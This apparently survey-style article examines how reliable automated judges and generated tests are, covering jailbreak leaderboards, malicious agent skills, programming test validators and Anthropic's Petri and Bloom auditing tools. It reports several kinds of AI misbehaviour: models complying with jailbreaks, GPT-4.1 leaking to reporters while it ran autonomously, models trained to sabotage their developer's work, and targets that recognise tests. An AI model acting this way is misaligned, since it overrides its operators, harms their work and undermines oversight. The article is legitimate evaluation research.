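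The paper's main example also shows how much judgement these decisions take. Claude refused a request for slurs to use against one ethnic group. An altered version asked what slurs would be used against another group, and Claude listed some, describing the list as potentially useful for education or content moderation. It did so again in all four repeats. The altered request no longer says that the user wants to use the slurs, so its intent had arguably changed. The list supposedly contradicts a claim that Claude's answers are not "unfair or stereotyped", but that claim comes from a passage about a multiple-choice test of bias. A reviewer could reasonably have rejected this failure for either reason.

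The three reviewers often disagreed. Kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.56 for checking the flags and 0.46 for deciding whether refusal was the right test of a claim. Moshood and colleagues call both values moderate.

The reviewers also read only flagged cases, so nobody knows how many failures the judges missed. The judges did not flag 3,105 attempts. If 1% of those were real failures, the judges missed about 31, more than the 19 that the reviewers confirmed.

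### A judge that misses more than it invents

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked both kinds of error. Their organisation, FAR.AI, tests whether common jailbreaks can get leading models to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, scores each reply on whether it helps with the harmful request, whether it addresses the attacker's original goal, and how much it contains of the harmful content listed in advance for that goal. It flags a reply only if all three scores are high enough.

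Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 attempts. The judge wrongly flagged 8 of the 354 unsuccessful attacks as successful (2.3%) and missed 58 of the 246 successful ones (23.6%). Two people independently labelled a fifth of the sample, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.80.

If the bank's judge had these error rates, its precision would be about 25% when the assistant failed in 1% of attempts and about 93% when it failed in 30%.

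The sample included 200 randomly chosen replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, models on which attacks rarely succeeded. The judge flagged two of the replies, both wrongly. It labelled 99% of them correctly, but its precision was zero because the 200 replies included no successful attacks.

The other 400 replies came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues chose them so that about half had been flagged, which affects the published error rates. In this group, 188 of 194 flags were right and 58 of 206 passes were wrong, so the judge missed 23.6% of the successful attacks. If it flagged only one reply in five across a whole run, and the same shares of its flags and passes were right, it would flag about 194 successful attacks in 1,000 replies and miss about 225. It would then miss 54% of the successful attacks, and its false-positive rate would be about 1%. A tester who uses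 the published rates to predict another run therefore needs to know how the sample was chosen.

The team also had reviewers recheck the 84 replies where the judge and the first human label disagreed. Without knowing either verdict, the reviewers changed 18 labels to match the judge, including all five that had marked attacks on GPT-5.5 as successful. Before these changes, the judge's error rates were 2.9% and 28.5%. Correcting careless labels makes sense, but nobody rechecked the 516 replies where the judge and the first reviewer had agreed, so the recheck could only make the judge look better.

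For the leaderboard, misses matter more than false alarms. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 harmful goals in a subject. A useless jailbreak would need 54 false alarms to qualify, which is very unlikely at a false alarm rate of 2.3%. But a jailbreak that works on 90% of the goals would usually fall short, because a judge that misses 23.6% of successes would flag only about 69% of the replies on average. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro among 1,000 combinations of techniques, and the true numbers are probably higher. Timm and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

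They argue that the misses don't affect the comparison between models. The judge missed 23% of the successful attacks on Grok 4.3 and 25% of those on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and these similar rates support the argument for those two models. Comparing subjects is riskier, because the judge missed 33% of successes in biology and 11% in cybersecurity. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Their safeguards may be stronger in biology, but the judge was also most likely to overlook successes there, which could make the models seem safer than they are.

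### A search that keeps going until the judge says yes

A smaller audit, in *Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), found mistakes in only one direction. The paper studies agents that load skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and scripts. A malicious skill might make an agent copy private files while it does an ordinary task. The researchers used one judge to help build a collection of such attacks and another to measure how often the attacks succeeded against a defence.

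For each judge, the researchers checked equal numbers of reported successes and failures against the record of the agent's actions. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing, not if it just read the malicious instruction. They upheld 88% of the first judge's reported successes and 96% of the second's. They overturned none of the reported failures, so every error they found overstated the attacks' success.

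The first judge may have done worse because of how the researchers built the collection. An attacking agent kept rewriting a skill until the judge reported a success or the attempts ran out, and the researchers kept only the skills reported as successes. Any false success therefore ended the search and entered the collection. If the 88% figure holds for all 206 attacks that the paper calls confirmed, about 25 of them had not worked when the judge approved them.

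Yang and colleagues warn that finding no missed successes doesn't mean the judges never miss any. The audits covered 32% of the cases from building the collection and 18% of those from the final tests. The leaderboard's judge, by contrast, made 58 mistakes that understated success and eight that overstated it. A judge that must find three separate signs of success before it flags a reply will tend to miss some successes, so the direction of the errors depends partly on how much evidence the researchers require.

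### What the judges take harm to mean

Many red-teaming studies don't define what they count as harm. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming language models. Five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the model that judged the outputs. Sixty-six of the papers reported an attack success rate, but only 13 used human labels.

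The researchers then ran eight judges from this literature on the same replies. Four of the judges were GPT-4o with different instructions. The replies came from two older open models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, which the researchers attacked with GCG, a method that adds a computer-optimised string to a harmful request. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 replies and found 48 successful attacks.

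| Judge | Successes missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 22% |
| GPT-4o, score, no criteria for harm | 16 | 16 | 67% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria for harm | 10 | 12 | 76% |
| GPT-4o, score, with criteria | 7 | 24 | 63% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 9 | 8 | 83% |

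When GPT-4o gave a score without criteria, it produced an attack success rate of 4.6%, the same as the human labels. But a third of its flags were wrong, and it missed a third of the successes. The two kinds of error cancelled out in the total, so the matching rate would not help an engineer who had to fix the flagged failures.

Some of the differences were plain mistakes. The human reviewer rejected 34 of OpenAI Moderation's flags on Llama 3 replies, and 32 of those replies contained refusal phrases. Most were answers to requests about bombs or other weapons. OpenAI Moderation was given only the reply, not the request, and the mention of bombs apparently triggered the flags.

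Other differences came from the judges' criteria. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, so it missed many fake news stories and reviews. Some judges count any reply that complies with the request, while others count only output that could do harm. The human reviewer used both standards. For hacking or weapons, steps toward the goal were enough even if they wouldn't work, but a fake news story had to be believable enough to cause harm. The reviewer counted as a failed attack one reply that agreed to explain how to make a bomb but then gave a recipe for sauce.

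The choice of judge could also change which model looked safer. The attacks succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of those to Llama 3 according to the human labels, a difference that could easily be chance. The rates were 4.4% and 1.9% with the HarmBench classifier, and 3.5% and 7.7% with OpenAI Moderation. The success rate also depended on the cutoff for harm. When GPT-4o scored harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% if only a score of 5 did.

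Wan and colleagues treat their labels as one reference point rather than the truth, since a single person made them. Another reviewer might agree with a judge on some of the parodies and half-useful instructions, but would be unlikely to count 32 refusals as successful attacks.

### When success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons of attack success rates have no sound basis. A comparison is sound only if the rates are meant to measure the same quantity and the measurements are accurate enough to support the conclusion.

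The paper that introduced the Generation Exploitation attack reported a success rate of 89% for it and 31% for GCG. The first figure counted a goal as met if the most promising of 392 replies succeeded, while the second used a single reply per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under one treatment against three-year survival under another. A larger sample wouldn't make the two rates comparable, because they measure different things.

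Even when two studies define success in the same way, the judge can create a difference. In the notation used earlier, a judge with recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* will on average report

attack success rate = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is how often the target really fails. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two targets that both fail half the time and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. If its recall is 0.9 and its false-positive rate is 0.3 on one target, it will report a rate of 60%. If they are 0.76 and 0.16 on the other, it will report 46%. The first target looks clearly worse, although the two are equally safe.

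They cite a case where this seems to have happened. Researchers noticed that judges often classified one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding as harmful, a mistake that was rare with other models. Error rates can also vary by attack, since an attack that confuses the target may produce odd replies that the judge misclassifies. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to report a judge's error rates separately for each target and attack. Timm and colleagues do this for targets, which gives their claim about Grok and Gemini some credibility.

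The formula also shows that a low measured failure rate can come entirely from the judge's errors. With the leaderboard judge's published error rates, the measured rate would be 2.3% for a target that never failed and about 39% for one that failed half the time. The judge therefore slightly overstates failure rates for the safest targets and considerably understates them for the weakest.

### Why 6% and 96% are compatible

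Reviewers upheld 6% of the flags from LEST and 96% of the flags in the leaderboard's labelled sample. Most of that gap probably comes from how common real failures were. In the labelled sample, 41% of attacks had succeeded, while in LEST reviewers found 19 real failures in 3,417 attempts, or about 0.6%. At LEST's failure rate, only about 16% of the leaderboard judge's flags would be correct, based on its published error rates.

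Invalid prompts could account for the rest. Without LEST's 159 invalid flags and 40 unsettled ones, 19 of the remaining 113 flags are real, or 17%, almost the same as the 16% predicted for the leaderboard's judge. The match is partly luck, because LEST's true prevalence is unknown and the published error rates depend on how Timm and colleagues chose their sample. But it suggests that LEST's judges were not unusually bad at reading replies to valid prompts, and that few of these flags were real because real failures were very rare.

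Invalid prompts did far more damage in one study than in the other because the judges had different tasks. LEST's judges decided only whether a model had refused or complied, so a harmless answer to a prompt that had become harmless still led to a flag. The leaderboard's judge compared each reply with the attacker's original goal. If a jailbreak distorted the request, a reply to the distorted version was supposed to fail that check, and the human reviewers followed the same rule. A bank could copy this by giving its judge both the rewritten prompt and the rule the test was meant to check.

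Wan and colleagues found that precision ranged from 22% to 83% across eight judges. Since every judge evaluated the same replies, from the same attacks and targets, the spread has to come from the judges' mistakes, cutoffs and definitions of harm rather than from prevalence.

Human review also leaves some uncertainty. In LEST, the reviewers left about twice as many flags unsettled as they confirmed. They also needed different knowledge for different replies. Wan and colleagues point out that someone who can program can tell whether a piece of code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. Timm and colleagues used experienced red-teamers who were not specialists in weapons or biology. For technical requests, they assessed whether a reply was specific enough for an expert to check, but not whether it was correct. Some of the successful attacks they confirmed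 may therefore have produced detailed instructions that would not work.

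## Generated tests whose validity a program can check

Three people had to read LEST's prompts to find that just over half of its flags came from prompts that had lost their harmful intent. For some kinds of test, a program can check whether a test is valid. The clearest case is code written by language models, which developers often test on problems from programming competitions. Each problem states which inputs are allowed, such as a list of at most 100,000 positive whole numbers, so a program called an input validator can reject illegal inputs before anyone counts the results. Testers can also get correct outputs easily by running solutions that the competition has already accepted.

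### Reaching inputs that random search misses

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem that asks for the total distance from every node of a tree to its root. A slow program adds up each path separately. Random trees have short paths, so the slow program usually finishes in time. To make it time out, a test needs a large tree that forms one long chain, which a random generator is very unlikely to produce and a language model can't reliably write out in full.

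Their pipeline, HardTestGen, therefore has GPT-4o write programs that generate most of the inputs. Some of these programs produce random inputs within the problem's limits. For yes-or-no problems, GPT-4o writes a separate program for each answer, because random inputs might nearly always have the answer "no", which would let a solution that always prints "no" pass. GPT-4o also describes several flawed solutions and writes programs that produce inputs on which those solutions would fail. It writes only ten small inputs per problem directly.

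GPT-4o also writes the validator, and the pipeline drops every input the validator rejects. It then runs up to eight human-written solutions on the remaining inputs. If two solutions agree on more than 90% of those inputs, their shared outputs become the expected answers.

The table shows how well different tests sorted programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, averaged over four difficulty levels. TACO and CodeContests are older test collections. A language model wrote TACO's inputs directly, while a program made CodeContests' inputs by altering existing ones.

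| Tests | Passing programs that are wrong | Correct programs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| TACO | 39% | 21% |
| CodeContests | 48% | 14% |
| HardTestGen, directly written inputs only | 58% | 8% |
| With random or per-answer inputs added | 35% | 8% |
| With inputs aimed at flawed solutions added | 21% | 8% |

Adding new kinds of input cut the share of passing programs that were wrong from 58% to 21%. The share of correct programs that failed rose by only 0.6 percentage points, and by no more than 1.9 points for programs written by two other models and by people. The broader search added very few false alarms because the pipeline could discard illegal inputs and had the right answer for nearly all the others.

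HardTestGen did less well on human-written programs. About 21% of the programs that passed its tests were wrong, compared with 19% for TACO. However, TACO's tests rejected 19% of the correct programs, compared with only 7% for HardTestGen.

### Coverage of known mistakes

When testers have a collection of wrong programs, they can measure coverage directly. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, introduced a benchmark called TestCase-Eval, which contains 500 problems from the competition site Codeforces and 200 wrong human-written solutions to each. A model reads a problem and writes *N* inputs. Its coverage is

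Cov@*N* = |*F*(*t*₁) ∪ … ∪ *F*(*t*ₙ)| / |*F*|

where *F*(*t*ᵢ) is the set of wrong programs that input *t*ᵢ exposes, the union runs over all *N* inputs, and *F* is the set of all the wrong programs.

Suppose there are ten wrong programs. One input exposes programs 1 to 4, another exposes 3 to 6, and a third exposes 1 to 4 again. Cov@*N* is 40% after one input, 60% after two and still 60% after three, because the third input exposes no new programs. An attack success rate would count that input as another success.

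Qwen3-32B, the best of the 19 models tested, covered 51% of the wrong programs with one input and 96% with 20. GPT-4.1 covered 45% and 80%. Two strong human competitors covered 56% and 97%, though they attempted only 20 of the problems. The gap between the people and Qwen3-32B was much larger when the task was to write one input that exposed a particular wrong program, with success rates of 93% and 44%. So these models, all from 2025 or earlier, could cover many wrong programs with a set of tests but were much worse at finding the flaw in a specific program.

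Cov@*N* counts wrong programs rather than distinct mistakes, so if 150 of the 200 programs share a mistake, one input can reach 75% coverage. It also leaves out wrong programs that the competition's own tests missed, because the collection contains only solutions that Codeforces rejected.

### Auditing the official tests

Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, looked for wrong programs that official tests had accepted. For each problem, they gave five coding agents the problem statement and one correct solution, and had each agent write up to 50 inputs. They then ran these inputs on 20,375 accepted programs for 106 problems from AtCoder, another competition site. The agents saw neither those programs nor the official tests.

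A program counted as wrong only if it crashed or disagreed with the majority of eight accepted solutions on an input that a validator accepted. Inputs from OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, made 729 programs fail repeatably. The researchers withdrew 125 of these findings, 123 of them from a single problem, after comparing the eight solutions with a larger group of accepted programs. Another 15 programs failed only because of small rounding differences, which left 589 wrong programs, or 81% of the repeatable failures. Independently written solutions later agreed with every expected output behind these findings.

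Together, the five agents exposed 906 wrong programs. The researchers dropped another 1,094 programs that had failed only on illegal inputs, none of which came from Codex's results. Without this legality check, more than half of the combined findings would have been invalid.

Yet when the researchers ran the validators over the test sets, at most 3.8% of any agent's inputs were illegal. Correct programs rely on the limits in the problem statement, so one illegal input can make many of them fail at once. With up to 200 accepted programs per problem, a few illegal inputs can produce hundreds of false findings. The same selection effect made most of LEST's flags invalid.

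The official tests still caught 1,136 wrong programs that Codex's tests missed, so the agents' inputs are better as an addition to the official tests than as a replacement. The agents seem to be most useful after a search has found the common mistakes. On problems from TestCase-Eval, a single random input exposed more wrong programs than a single input from an agent. But random inputs soon began to repeat, and each later input from the agent added almost six times as much new coverage.

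### What happens when the validator is wrong

A lenient validator admits illegal inputs, which can make correct programs fail. For example, a problem may be to order a set of tasks by their dependencies, with a guarantee that no task depends on itself, even indirectly. If an input breaks that guarantee, no correct answer exists. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran validators on the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests, and only 67.1% passed. In more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems they studied, the CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. They attribute this to the illegal inputs and the lack of a way to accept alternative correct answers.

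Illegal inputs can also make weak tests look stronger. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) removed the illegal inputs from the newer CodeContests+ collection, and the share of wrong programs that its tests rejected fell from 82.18% to 82.08%. Some wrong programs had failed only because of an illegal input. The drop was small because very few of the collection's inputs were illegal.

A validator that is too strict discards legal inputs, especially unusual ones. It might reject a list with a single item or a number exactly at the permitted maximum. Programmers often forget to handle these cases, so discarding them can hide real failures. Excessive strictness is also harder to notice than leniency, because a discarded input never produces a flag for anyone to question.

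Wang and colleagues describe two common causes of bad validators. In one, the model interprets a constraint correctly but writes faulty code for it, which running the example inputs from the problem statement can reveal. In the other, the model misses a constraint altogether, and they know of no automatic check for that. HardTestGen's instructions even let GPT-4o skip a constraint that would take too long to verify, on the grounds that a generator will rarely break it. That seems to have worked fairly well, since 97.3% of HardTestGen's inputs later passed Shi and colleagues' stricter validators.

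Shi and colleagues test each validator with an agent that writes illegal inputs the validator might accept and legal edge cases it might reject. The agent repairs the validator whenever it makes either mistake. People had to intervene in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems where checking an input can itself be difficult.

*AutoCode* (2025) describes a method that needs fewer resources. A model writes three validators, and the system keeps the one that correctly classifies the most inputs in a set of 10 legal and 30 narrowly illegal ones. Rejecting every input would score 30 out of 40, while accepting every input would score 10. The method therefore penalises leniency more than strictness, which suits a tester who wants few false alarms better than one who is looking for edge cases.

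Xie and colleagues required their validators to accept every official AtCoder input. The validators also rejected all 62 of the correctly formatted but illegal inputs that the researchers tried. With only 62 trials, the true rate of wrongly accepted inputs could still be about 5%. The researchers argue correctly that an overly strict validator could only lower their count of wrong programs, but it could also hide whole kinds of mistake. Accepting the official inputs offers limited reassurance, because the researchers were looking for mistakes that those inputs had failed to expose.

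### Tests with only partial checks

No program can fully check whether an altered photograph still shows a cat, or whether a rewritten message still asks for a forbidden refund. Riccio and Tonella studied this problem for image classifiers in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2023), comparing two automated validators with 220 human assessors on images from five generators. The validators accepted 84% of the images and matched the human judgments 78% of the time, but they were less reliable on more detailed images. Even a valid image could have the wrong expected label. For example, a generator might bend a handwritten 4 until it is a clear 9, and a classifier that answers "9" would then be marked wrong.

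One way round this is to predict how a change to the input should affect the output, without saying what the output should be. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, use it to test language models that act as judges. In one example, the original text describes a neighbourhood energy programme in neutral terms. The altered version adds a sentence that compares a residents' association to a daycare room and suggests sending it large print with pictures. A judge of toxicity should not give the altered text a lower score, apart from small random variation:

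*s*(altered) ≥ *s*(original) − *ε*

This test doesn't require anyone to decide how toxic either text is. It is weak on its own, though, because a judge that gave every text the same score would pass. SANE includes other requirements, such as one on the range of scores a judge uses, which should help catch a judge like that.

The right prediction depends on what the judge is supposed to measure. Extra detail should lower a summary's score for concision but may raise its score for coverage. SANE therefore has an agent read the judge's instructions and write recipes for it, each consisting of a change and its expected effect. A generated case is valid only if it meets three conditions:

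- The recipe fits what the judge is meant to measure.
- The altered text really contains the change that the recipe describes.
- The expected effect applies to this particular text.

Suppose a bank tests a judge that scores replies for unauthorised refund promises. The recipe adds a refund promise to a reply and expects the score not to fall. A recipe that added a spelling mistake and expected a higher score would fail the first condition, because spelling has nothing to do with refunds. If the generator adds only "we will look into it", the case fails the second condition, because those words don't promise a refund. If the bank's policy already entitles the customer to the money, the case fails the third, because the promise is authorised.

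The probability that a case is valid is the product of three probabilities:

Pr(valid) = Pr(*A*) × Pr(*Z* | *A*) × Pr(*I* | *A*, *Z*)

*A*, *Z* and *I* stand for the three conditions in order, and the vertical bar means "given". If each probability is 90%, 73% of cases are valid. SANE keeps a recipe only if more than half of its sampled cases are valid, so a recipe with five sampled cases needs at least three valid ones.

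Ludwick and Hsiao compared SANE with the Judge Reliability Harness, which uses a fixed set of recipes written by people. Across five kinds of judge, SANE produced 108 suitable recipes, compared with seven from the harness. After validation, SANE had 3.7 times as many usable groups of tests as the harness, with a similar rate of valid cases. SANE found weaknesses in all five kinds of judge, while the harness found none in the judges of professionalism and toxicity.

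A method that produces more tests that pass an automatic check doesn't necessarily produce better tests. Better evidence of quality comes from ranking 11 models that judged whether summaries were faithful to their sources. SANE's ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with a ranking based on human labels, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship, while the harness's ranking had a correlation of 0.10. This is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of judge. Language models also decide whether SANE's cases are valid, so they could make the same mistakes as the generator, which a competition's input validator would not.

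### Representative samples and searches for failures

A set of valid tests can still give the wrong failure rate. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows this with a system that tells dogs from cats, recognising 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy on a random German pet is 90.7%. Both testers could have got this figure by weighting their results to match that ratio.

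Wiesbrock concludes that a test set must contain ordinary and critical situations in proportion to how often they occur, not merely include every kind. For systems such as obstacle detectors on trains, he proposes describing the possible situations, estimating their frequencies and how they depend on each other, and drawing tests from that model.

The accuracy of the result depends on the estimated frequencies. Suppose the bank's assistant fails on 30% of complaints and 1% of other messages. If the bank assumes that complaints make up 1% of messages, it will estimate a failure rate of about 1.3%. If complaints actually make up 3%, the true rate is about 1.9%.

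Representative sampling is also a slow way to find rare failures. If the assistant reveals another customer's details in one conversation out of 10,000, the bank would need about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A search that concentrates on questions about other people's accounts might find the same failure in a few dozen attempts, because those questions are far more common in its tests than in real use. STELLAR also concentrates its search, by recombining the requests that drew the worst replies.

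Weighting can't fully correct for this, since the bank wouldn't know how often customers send prompts like the generated ones. A simpler solution is to run two sets of tests. One would be a random sample of real conversations, which would keep repeated questions about overdraft fees because customers often ask them. The other would search for failures, and there the bank can discard the repeats.

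## Automated audits of frontier models and the transcripts left for people

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, also use generated tests to search for failures. A program can't detect many of the failures that worry them, such as deceiving a user or quietly sabotaging a task, with a simple rule. Some appear only after dozens of messages, so each test leaves a long transcript that someone has to interpret.

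In 2025, Anthropic built three agents to do parts of an audit and tested them on models with deliberately planted problems. The first looked for a hidden goal. Working alone under realistic conditions, it found the goal in 13% of attempts, and pooling many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. The second wrote tests for a behaviour named by a researcher, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The third held hundreds of conversations in search of anything concerning. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing many possibly concerning transcripts for a person to review.

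Anthropic used this broad-search agent when it and OpenAI tested each other's models that summer. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe thousands of simulated conversations, which they assessed using summaries by Anthropic's model Claude and their own reading. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought, under instructions that stressed its full autonomy. The testing agent considered whether the model might alert the public, then added a notice about a file of press contacts to a tool's output. GPT-4.1 emailed the reporters. Bowman and colleagues call the addition "somewhat gratuitous". A whistleblowing score would record the leak but not how strongly the test suggested it, which a person can see by reading the transcript.

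### How Petri works

In October 2025, Anthropic released an open-source tool for audits of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a researcher begins by writing seeds, each usually a paragraph describing a situation and what to look for. A seed for the bank might describe a customer who claims a manager approved a refund, and account records that show no approval.

Petri's generator, which Anthropic calls the auditor, turns the seed into a conversation. It writes the target's instructions, plays the customer, and invents the target's tools and the results they return. If the target refuses, the generator can rewind the conversation and try something else. Each seed gets its own generator, so many audits can run at once.

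A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, including deception of the user and self-preservation. It has to quote the relevant passages before it writes its summary. Anthropic found that this requirement made it much less likely to invent details. The researchers sort the transcripts by score, read the most interesting ones, and revise their seeds.

Some of the 36 dimensions are meant to reduce false alarms. Judges occasionally marked a transcript as misaligned against the scoring instructions, apparently because something else in it stood out. Adding dimensions such as "disappointing behaviour" gave them another place to record what they had noticed. Anthropic reports that this helped, but describes the evidence as anecdotal.

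The generator can also invalidate a test. In the whistleblowing tests, the researchers wanted to see whether a target working on its own would report wrongdoing. Sometimes the generator set the target up as an ordinary assistant instead, so the target told the user about the problem and waited. The generator then asked leading questions such as "Are there any authorities that should know?" If the target contacted the authorities after that, the test had measured how it responded to a hint. The result was invalid for much the same reason as LEST's altered prompts, although here the change happened halfway through a conversation.

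### What the pilot's scores mean

Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Five models took turns as generator and judge, so each target produced 555 transcripts and received 2,775 sets of scores. The 14 targets produced 7,770 transcripts in total, many of them tens of thousands of tokens (short pieces of text) long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results on most dimensions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for deceiving users without being asked to.

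Some of those transcripts reflect problems with the tool. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the generator, it mistakenly acted as the target in about 10% of transcripts and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30%. Two of the targets, accessed through an outside service, often misformatted tool calls, which made their results harder to interpret.

As a judge, GPT-5 gave three OpenAI models lower misalignment scores than the other judges did, but it mostly agreed with them about other targets. In preliminary tests, when the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only about 0.75 to 0.85. Anthropic argues that some inconsistency is useful in an exploratory search because it makes the judge less likely to overlook a whole group of transcripts every time. That makes sense for finding failures, but inconsistency also makes it harder to compare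 two models with similar scores.

Like CART's failure rates, a model's average score depends on the mix of tests and doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Anthropic therefore treats only the relative scores as generally informative. In its shorter account of the pilot, Anthropic calls the evaluation "very provisional" and says the most valuable uses of the tool combine the scores with careful reading.

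Reading transcripts helped the researchers investigate why several models had tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. From the transcripts of Claude Sonnet 3.7, they picked out four features of the scenarios that might explain it, then removed one at a time. Models reported less often when they had less autonomy, when the company's leaders were not involved, and when there was no real wrongdoing. Removing ominous remarks, such as a warning that a regulator must not find out, made a measurable difference to only two models.

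In the versions without wrongdoing, models sometimes tried to expose a company for putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic concludes that the models were responding partly to the story's narrative pattern. An engineer who saw only the whistleblowing scores might have tried to change when a model reports serious crimes without noticing that it also reports harmless acts.

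### Measuring a behaviour once someone has found it

Petri's seeds are too varied to measure how often a single behaviour occurs. Anthropic released another tool, Bloom, for that purpose two months after Petri. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) recommend using the tool after Petri. The bank might learn from Petri that its assistant sometimes invents an approval, then use Bloom to test how often this happens in 100 new situations.

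Bloom starts with a description of the behaviour and, if the researcher has them, some example transcripts. A model uses these to write scenarios. Another model simulates the user and the tools in each scenario, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how clearly the behaviour appeared. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7.

A setting controls how varied the scenarios are. At 0.2, a suite of 50 tests contains ten different scenarios and four variations of each. The variations show whether small details matter, but a reader who saw only the total would overestimate how many situations the suite covers.

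To check that Bloom's tests measured what they were supposed to, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to behave in ten odd ways and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one, so Bloom's scores were right and the comparison was a poor test of them.

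They also labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. These figures are encouraging, but the 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, so each behaviour had only three or four. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably gave the two an advantage.

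A high correlation doesn't guarantee an accurate elicitation rate, either. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high would still put them in nearly the right order, but transcripts that deserved a 5 or 6 would count as failures. Gupta and colleagues found that Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed most consistently at the top and bottom of the scale, so this is less of a worry for clear cases.

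Results also depend on the generator. For one planted trait, an exaggerated and growing cheerfulness, most generators produced a gap of about six points between the altered model and the ordinary one, but GPT-5 produced a gap of one point. A low elicitation rate can therefore mean that the target rarely misbehaves or that the generator is bad at provoking it. Zhang and colleagues found a similar dependence when they changed the generator in CART.

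### When the average hides the failures

Both tools reduce many transcripts to a few numbers and a summary, which can hide serious failures. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this on Anthropic's pre-release audit procedure in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. Petri then produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds, using its usual settings for such an audit.

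One of the researchers, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which versions were saboteurs without knowing how the team had trained each one. He got all five right, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless version.

The automated part of the audit did much worse. Its summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had scored nearly every act of sabotage correctly, but these acts were rare among so many transcripts. If ten transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 and the others average 2, the average is only 2.04.

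The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The scores for unprompted bizarre behaviour were especially useful. He could not have read all 2,100 transcripts in two hours, which allows less than four seconds for each, so the judge was valuable mainly for choosing which ones to read.

The saboteurs were unusually hard to distinguish by average scores, because even the harmless versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have stood out on their scores alone. In other respects the test was easy, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did and the researcher knew what kind of misconduct to look for. If a model did only slightly poor work, in ways that resembled honest mistakes, even a careful reading of a single transcript would not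 prove sabotage, and Treutlein and colleagues expect such a model to be much harder to catch.

### Targets that recognise a test

Even a valid test with an accurate judge can give an irrelevant result if the target recognises the test. Good behaviour may then be weak evidence of how the target behaves with real users. Bad behaviour can also mislead if the target treats an obviously artificial situation as fiction.

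Petri's early transcripts contained many clues that the target was being tested. Some messages had dates from 2024, before the end of the target's training data. Anthropic also compared the messages the generator wrote for simulated users with a large collection of human chats. The word "curious" appeared 233 times as often in the generated messages, which also contained 5.8 times as many questions.

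The next version, described in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), added a realism filter. At each turn, a separate model checks the generator's next action and sends it back for a rewrite if it looks too implausible, so only actions that pass reach the target.

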